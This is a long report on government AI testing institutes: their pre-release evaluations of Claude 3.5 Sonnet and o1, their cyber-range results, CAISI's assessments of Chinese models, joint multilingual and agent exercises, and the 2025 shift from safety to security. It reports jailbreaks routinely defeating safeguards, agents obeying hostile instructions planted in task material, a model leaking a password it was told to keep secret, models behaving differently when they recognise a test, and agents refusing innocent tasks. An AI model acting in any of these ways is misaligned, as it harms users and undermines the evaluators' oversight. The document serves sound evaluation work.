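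In the Sonnet report, the US and UK institutes published results from parallel tests of one model for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and "joint" meant that they compared methods and discussed how to interpret the findings.

To test hacking ability, the Americans used Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges in which the player must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The British used 47 tasks of the same type, 15 from a public competition and 32 that they commissioned privately or wrote themselves. Private tasks are useful because a model cannot have seen the answers in training. The table gives the main scores from the two official summaries and the technical reports.

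| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British hacking tasks, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American machine-learning tasks (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
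| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. The first British test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% means it solved five tasks instead of four. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks, which is about 13 percentage points here. Sonnet scored 36% at this level in the November report and 46% in the December report, where it was a comparison model and the set had 13 tasks. The December report also appears to contain an error, since its overview gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% but its detailed results give 36%.

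The biology test was larger, with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from the public benchmark LAB-Bench. Sonnet did worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when the testers gave it programming tools. Earlier evaluations had often tested models without tools and would have missed this. The American testers had covered ordinary laboratory knowledge, not knowledge of weapons, and they thought studies of people working in a real laboratory would be a better guide to the danger.

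British testers also had experts help Sonnet with some hacking tasks it had failed. The experts gave it hints or corrected individual steps to find out how much help it needed to finish. A model that fails alone may still be useful to a hacker who can get it past one obstacle.

US AISI and UK AISI both tried to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with known techniques, and UK AISI also used private ones. They routinely succeeded, which was consistent with earlier research on other models. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that a developer may have other protections against misuse, so this result alone was not enough to determine how risky the model was.

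The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that staff adjusted the prompts, added ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the whole test. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The low British score for software engineering may therefore reflect the early version's problems more than the released model's ability. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. Testing earlier gives the developer more time to make changes, but the model tested may be less like the final product.

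The clearest finding in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. It also solved every American hacking challenge that any of those models had solved. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking test, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology test.

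Neither institute would say whether either model was safe or fit for release. They spent far less on running the models than a human would have cost for the same work, so a user who spent more money or time might get better results. Most of the British institute's hacking tasks were at the two lowest skill levels, and none was as hard as the work state hackers do. The British institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

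### Harder tasks and larger budgets

In the o1 test, none of the five models solved any American challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Each attempt ended after 100 messages. A government would learn very little about the models of 2026 from tests on that scale, because most of those models would solve nearly everything at the lower levels.

The British institute now has 96 separate hacking tasks and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Of those 70, 27 are at practitioner or expert level. It also runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses that a model must exploit one after another. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. A model may use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in a single attempt.

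Models have improved very quickly on this range. The best model of August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8, or 15.6 with extra time, according to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which summarises the British results. No public model had finished the attack by March 2026. By July, four closed models had finished it, and the best of them succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. The range is easier than a real target because it has no defenders, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the builders made sure that a route through it existed.

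### The British institute's findings, resources and software

UK AISI publishes an overview of its results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

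The lower figure comes from the separate tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The upper figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when new. So the gap for long attacks was wider than it appears from the headline, although UK AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had only a few.

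The gap is roughly how long network defenders have to prepare before anyone can run today's best hacking abilities without a developer's safeguards. It may not stay at four to seven months, because the institute had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and did not know whether open models would match them as quickly. Cost also matters, since on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

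Most of the AI Security Institute's pre-release work stays private. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, enough to run many pre-release tests, and it recruits well even though it pays less than AI companies do. The institute has extended its partnership with Google DeepMind through a memorandum on research. It also works on topics other than security, including large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

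The UK AI Security Institute's most widely used product is probably its testing software, Inspect. Inspect includes a ready-made agent, so a tester can write a new task without also writing the program that connects the model to its tools. Several national institutes use it. The American center adapted Cybench to run on Inspect for the o1 test, and in 2026 it used Inspect's standard agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shared software makes results easier to compare, because differences in scores are less likely to come from testers using different agents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for private testing firms as well, if the government keeps paying for it.

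### American evaluations of Chinese models

The American center has published much less about American models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes no pre-release test of an American model after 2024. Most of the evaluations the center has published since then are of open-weight Chinese models, which it can download and test without permission. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the center to do this work.

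The first evaluation came out on 30 September 2025 and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American models to obey hostile instructions planted in the material they were working with. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

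Hartford, a defender of open-source AI, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. That objection does not address the center's key findings, which did not include backdoors or spyware. The complaint about politics is stronger. In the same announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that test scores cannot establish.

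The center explained its method more fully in May 2026, when it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine the results of different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from the design of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

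p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The eight-month figure comes from GPT-5, an American model that is eight months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and has similar ability.

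A single score of this kind hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics benchmark, but far behind on hacking challenges (32% against 71%), translating software between programming languages (44% against 78%) and abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). Weighting the subjects differently would have changed the gap. This helps explain why British testers, who tested only hacking and used different tasks, put the same model five months behind.

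DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was only about two months behind. The center replied that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and that two of them were not public, so no developer could have trained on those two. These are good precautions against picking convenient results, although outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks. The center also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics questions. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

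The price comparisons are easier to dispute. In 2025 the center reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it excluded American models that cost much more per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. In the British comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek appeared more than 40 times cheaper. Both comparisons can be correct, since the Americans looked for the cheapest domestic rival and the British looked for a frontier model with similar hacking skills.

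Safeguards are also difficult to compare, because the center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards on. It warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service. Testing a model without such safeguards is a reasonable way to learn what an attacker could do with downloaded weights, but it is a less fair way to compare two commercial services.

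CAISI's later evaluations are more mixed, which counts against the view that it only looks for faults. In December 2025 it called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then, but found it heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. In July 2026 it judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, and British evaluators reached the same conclusion using separate tasks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it helped develop working attacks on software when the task did not sound malicious, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

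Later that month the two institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Because it was already available online, they could report on it four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control over what the program runs, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes called their findings preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

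### How much voluntary testing can achieve

Access to unreleased closed models is still voluntary in both countries. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the British institute the early access that Sunak believed they had promised at Bletchley. The institute had said in February, however, that it was testing unreleased models, and it tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet within weeks of the report. The developers chose which models it could test, when and for how long.

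A tester in that position has a reason to avoid offending the company, though the published record gives this concern only limited support. Both institutes wrote in November 2024 that they could routinely defeat Sonnet's safeguards, and Anthropic kept supplying models despite the unflattering finding. But they published it after the release, when it could no longer pressure the company into a delay, and outsiders cannot tell what they chose to leave out.

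The main argument for the voluntary system is that companies cooperate more readily with a tester who cannot punish them. Engineers can give the tester a version of the model without its outer safeguards, explain its faults, and fix weaknesses before release. If a regulator asked for the same things, the company's lawyers might answer cautiously instead. The best evidence for this argument is the dozens of vulnerabilities the British institute has found. Even the EU's AI Office, which can compel access, prefers to begin with informal talks.

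However, a count of the vulnerabilities found does not show how many were fixed, and neither official summary of the 2024 tests mentions any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made as a result. Developers have every reason to accept an easy fix. Postponing a profitable release because of a private warning would take much more goodwill, and no published case shows whether they would do it. The companies' goodwill is also not enough by itself. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British, the institute had no legal right to them.

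## What the institutes have tested together, 2024 to 2026

Only two institutes ran the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Network has run three joint exercises of its own, and all ten members have taken some part. The exercises were mainly meant to teach members how to test, rather than to judge particular models. Members wanted to know whether different institutes get the same score when they give a model the same test, and if not, why.

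| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | First results February 2025, paper January 2026 | Paper January 2026 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each half |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Up to 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks with simulated tools, 119 hacking challenges |
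| Languages | 14, on one test only | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks only |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | A language model, then people | Two language models and people; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden text |

### The pilot of November 2024

Staff from the three institutes that led the pilot met weekly in October and November 2024 to test Llama 3.1. They used public benchmarks and knew that at least two of them were too easy to reveal much about the model.

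On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team scored 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that they traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these two settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. An error of six points is larger than many of the differences between models in the Sonnet and o1 reports, so institutes testing rival models separately could easily rank them in the wrong order.

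The British and American teams deliberately prompted the model differently in a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The British team gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The American team spent time refining detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and it scored 82.7. The American score is closer to what the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would see, so a score means little unless the tester explains which of the two it measures.

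The Americans also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have hurt its performance in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The multilingual exercise

In their next exercise, the members used native speakers to test whether a model's safeguards hold outside English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as lead authors. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them all, and each participating institute graded answers in one to three languages.

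*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but on privacy they did worse in English than in several other languages. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and generally strongest on intellectual property.

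Because the models handled some languages poorly, their safety was hard to measure. Asked in Cantonese, one model answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Some answers in Telugu had so little to do with the question that the annotator had to mark them harmless. Literal translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

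Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture and running every test several times. They reported only one run per language and had very few annotators for most languages.

### One model's safety score in Japanese

The Japanese results show how much a safety score can depend on who grades the answers. The table covers one model's answers to 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. "Grader" means the language model that graded the answers.

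| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Grader: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

The grader gave the model a safety score of 89.8% (359 of 400), while people gave it 79.8% (319 of 400). The grader raised no false alarms, but it caught only 41 of the 81 unacceptable answers. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 and gave a score of 97.3%, compared with 92.5% from people. The grader therefore made both models look safer than they were and narrowed the gap between them from 12.8 points to 7.5.

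Across all the languages, the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. It also missed an obvious failure in one French test, where the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader marked the attack as unsuccessful.

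Testers who can't have people read every answer can still correct for such errors by having them check a random sample. In the Japanese case, annotators judged 11% of the answers the grader accepted to be unacceptable, so people checking a random 100 of those answers would expect to find about 11 unacceptable ones. The real error rate may have been higher, because the annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked and may have gone along with some of them.

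Changing the language made an even bigger difference. The Japanese team also gave the same model 251 prompts containing instructions meant to override those it had already been given. These attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% of the time in Japanese, so a developer who tested only in English would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance in Japanese. On a much smaller set of questions about private information, the model scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

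### The exercise on AI agents

An agent can carry out harmful actions as well as describe them, so the members next tested models using tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on both halves of the exercise in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

In the half that Singapore led, two models worked with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing hostile instructions, or were so vague that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The stronger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. These rates were far below those in the multilingual exercise, though the models and tasks differed.

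An agent could fail without behaving unsafely, either by refusing an innocent request or by not getting its tools to work. This happened in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian team found that the weaker model did eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks about leaks because it was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

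The annotators may have added to the differences between languages. On 13 fraud tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the material, the Kenyan team always passed one model and never passed the other. The Japanese team's pass rates for the two models were 23% and 15%. Automated graders were less reliable than in the multilingual exercise. The better grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Seah and colleagues recommended agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass and reporting each type of task separately.

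In the half that Britain led, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. The choice of challenges mattered most. The models succeeded in more than half of their attempts on the easier set and about a tenth on the harder one. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set by 39% but hardly affected the other's.

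Some of the failures were the testers' fault. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Results also varied between attempts by the same model, which succeeded in some and failed in others on about half of the easier challenges, so a single run could easily have misled the testers.

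Raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and Claude Opus 4.6 later got further on the British institute's simulated network when given extra time.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, to work out common practices. They published the results in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on eight points:

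- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
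- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should state how uncertain a result is and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points come directly from the joint exercises. But none includes a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of runs or an acceptable rate of disagreement between automated graders and people, so very different testing practices would satisfy them.

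The members and the companies they met left five questions open: whether every test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm, what to prioritize when time and money are short, which details to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

When its members met again, in Seoul in July 2026, the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests graded by software or another model, and assumes that the evaluator uses an existing benchmark.

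Evaluators should begin with the purpose of the test, such as comparing two models or judging whether one could help hackers. They should then define exactly what they want to measure and check that the benchmark measures it. A benchmark cannot help anyone choose between the leading models if they all score nearly full marks.

Under the guidance, grading should always be the same for every model so that results are comparable. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The differing prompts in the pilot's reading test would therefore have been acceptable in a study of best performance, but the faulty reading of answers on GSM8K would not.

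During capability elicitation, testers who keep adjusting prompts until the score goes up may end up with prompts that suit only those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting prompts, and the remaining 20–30%, which testers do not look at beforehand, for the final score.

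This protects against false improvement but makes the final score less precise. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute describes a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar sets of questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If the testers kept only 25 questions for the final score and the model got 21 right, the interval would be about 65% to 94%. A small benchmark may therefore have too few questions for both careful elicitation and a useful comparison. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for adjustment.

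Evaluators should keep complete logs of inputs and outputs for the model and any automated grader. They should also record the model's version and hosting company, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, and mark which runs were trials. Another team could then find a fault like the one in Singapore's first GSM8K score without repeating the whole test.

The last part of the guidance covers common faults. A model may cheat by looking up the answers online, or behave differently because it recognises a test. A hosting company may run a weakened version of the model, so the Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own scores. It also advises them to have people check a representative sample of an automated grader's verdicts, but does not specify how much disagreement between the people and the grader is too much.

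The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. These are the parts of testing that matter most for frontier models. The members plan to work on agents next.

### The papers on the open questions

Individual members wrote papers on some of the questions left open in San Diego. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, including any ties to the developer. It recommended withholding material that could help attackers, such as working jailbreaks and questions about weapons. It also recommended withholding much of each benchmark, because developers might otherwise train their models on the questions. Developers and trusted governments could receive more than the public. Its paper also mentions a contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit on the risks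 that a test addresses.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use products that combine a model with search, filters and other tools. A bank's chatbot might be unsafe because of the documents it can access, even if the underlying model does well in tests. The institute recommended using realistic test environments and data, grading with a mix of fixed rules, language models and people, and examining how a system reached its result.

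France's institute, INESIA, wrote a paper on how to test with limited time, money and access. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends that evaluators first ask who will use a result and which findings would change that person's decision. They should then run cheap tests and look more closely only where those reveal something. This approach saves money, but the joint exercises suggest that a cheap test in English with an automated grader could have missed most of the weaknesses that the Japanese team found.

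### Who did the work

Singapore did the most in the joint exercises. It helped lead all three, ran the main tests, first in ten languages and later in nine, and wrote the instructions for annotators. Britain led the hacking tests and is coordinating the Network in 2026.

Every member took an active part. Canada did the grading for Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Australia did it for Mandarin. France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea worked in their own languages, and Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks. The EU's role in the multilingual exercise is less clear, because it participated but wrote none of the language reports. Its AI Office later ran hacking tests. Australia took part before it had an institute through outside researchers, including the national science agency's Data61 and the Gradient Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international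 testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia's new institute contributed to the July 2026 guidance.

The members contributed people and software rather than special access to models. The Network has named only open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral and Google. The agent exercise also included a closed model, which the Network did not name.

The American center co-led the pilot but was not a listed participant in the other two exercises. It did, however, supply the code for one of the two sets of hacking challenges, host the San Diego meeting, and write a paper with the British institute on how to analyse test logs. Its largest contribution is probably NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, which the Network's document refers readers to at almost every step. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that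 the San Diego agreement reflected much of the center's work and that the center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The United States has kept much of its influence over how others test models while doing less of the shared testing.

### What the cooperation has produced

The members have found faults in their methods, some of which one institute working alone would probably have missed. Singapore might have kept its wrong GSM8K score if two other teams had not run the same test. No single institute had native speakers of all the languages. The members have also learned to use each other's software, which makes it easier to repeat a test elsewhere.

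The exercises have produced much less knowledge about frontier models. The Network has not published a joint test of an unreleased model, and the models it used were old by the time the full papers appeared. Getting from the pilot to a guidance document took 20 months, and the document still leaves out agents. The most useful joint findings about current models have come from work by smaller groups, such as the British and American report on Kimi K3.

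No member has publicly accepted another's test of a model in place of its own. The members came closest in the multilingual exercise, when most of them graded answers that Singapore had generated, but Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to check for differences. To rely on each other's results, the members would have to agree on what a score means and how much evidence is enough, and developers would have to let them share confidential findings. Until then, a developer that wants to work with several institutes may have to go through several sets of tests.

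## 2025: the move from safety to security

Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American center and the Network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. In engineering, safety usually means preventing accidents, and security means protecting against people who intend harm. In AI policy, "safety" had come to cover more, including biased answers and the possibility that people could lose control of a model. DSIT had made the British institute responsible for both safety and security in 2023, so its new name alone did not show which work would stop.

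### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as he later notified Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). It was one of many revocations in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which he justified on the general ground that Biden's government had embedded "radical practices" in every federal agency.

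Trump gave a reason specific to AI three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He wrote that existing policies acted as barriers to innovation, and that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His policy was to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

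The revocation ended the order's instruction that the Commerce Department require developers to report on their most powerful models. It did not abolish the American institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). But the institute had no basis in statute, so a new commerce secretary could change its name and purpose without asking Congress.

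### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories included China, India and eight of the Network's ten members. The other two members, Britain and the United States, did not sign.

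The statement is mostly about access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and market concentration. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The British government gave this kind of gap as its reason for not signing. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security. British minister Twycross (2025) repeated this almost word for word five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

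The complaint was a fair description of the text, but it is less clear why a government that mostly agreed with a non-binding statement would refuse to sign it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government objected to. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved chances to work closely with American partners. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought Britain was risking its reputation as a leader on safe AI.

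The United States gave no formal reason, the Law Gazette reported. The best guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on its technology companies. His best-known line, quoted in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The American institute's staff were not on the guest list, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

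Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement for different reasons. Britain wanted it to go further on security, while Vance objected to the whole direction of international rule-making on AI.

### The two mandates before and after

By June 2025 both governments had redefined their institutes' purposes. In the table, the American column for 2023–24 combines Biden's order with what the Commerce Department and NIST asked of the institute and its partners.

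| | British institute, 2023 | British institute, from February 2025 | American institute, 2023–24 | American center, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons, hacking, disinformation | Weapons, hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse | Weapons, hacking | Weapons, hacking |
| Bias | Included | Excluded | "AI fairness" among the skills sought from partners | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Included in the order's definition of powerful models | Not mentioned |
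| Foreign models | No specific instruction | Test models from any country | No specific instruction | Assess adversaries' models |
| Standards | Develop methods and good practice | Develop methods and good practice | Help develop voluntary standards | Help develop voluntary standards and secure American dominance of international ones |

### The British institute: crime in, bias out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended. The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. One of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's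 science laboratory to assess frontier models, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This conflicts with the institute's founding documents. At the launch in 2023, ministers promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). DSIT's policy paper also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things the institute would probably test.

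Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance. He did not say that either programme would test frontier models before release, which the institute is unusually well placed to do.

He kept loss of control within the remit. In the same letter, he cited the warning in Bengio's international report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country must not ignore this.

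Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models had been within its scope since 2023, but the emphasis on origin was new. He told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously" but that Britain had to examine everyone's models. He probably had China in mind, though he did not name it.

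### The American center: near closure and a new purpose

The American institute came much closer to disappearing. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, a month after NIST's director had left. On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting people on probation, typically those in their first year. That included most of the institute's staff. Meyer reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

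Those reports described planned cuts. Whatever cuts followed, the institute was still operating in June, and in September it published its comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones.

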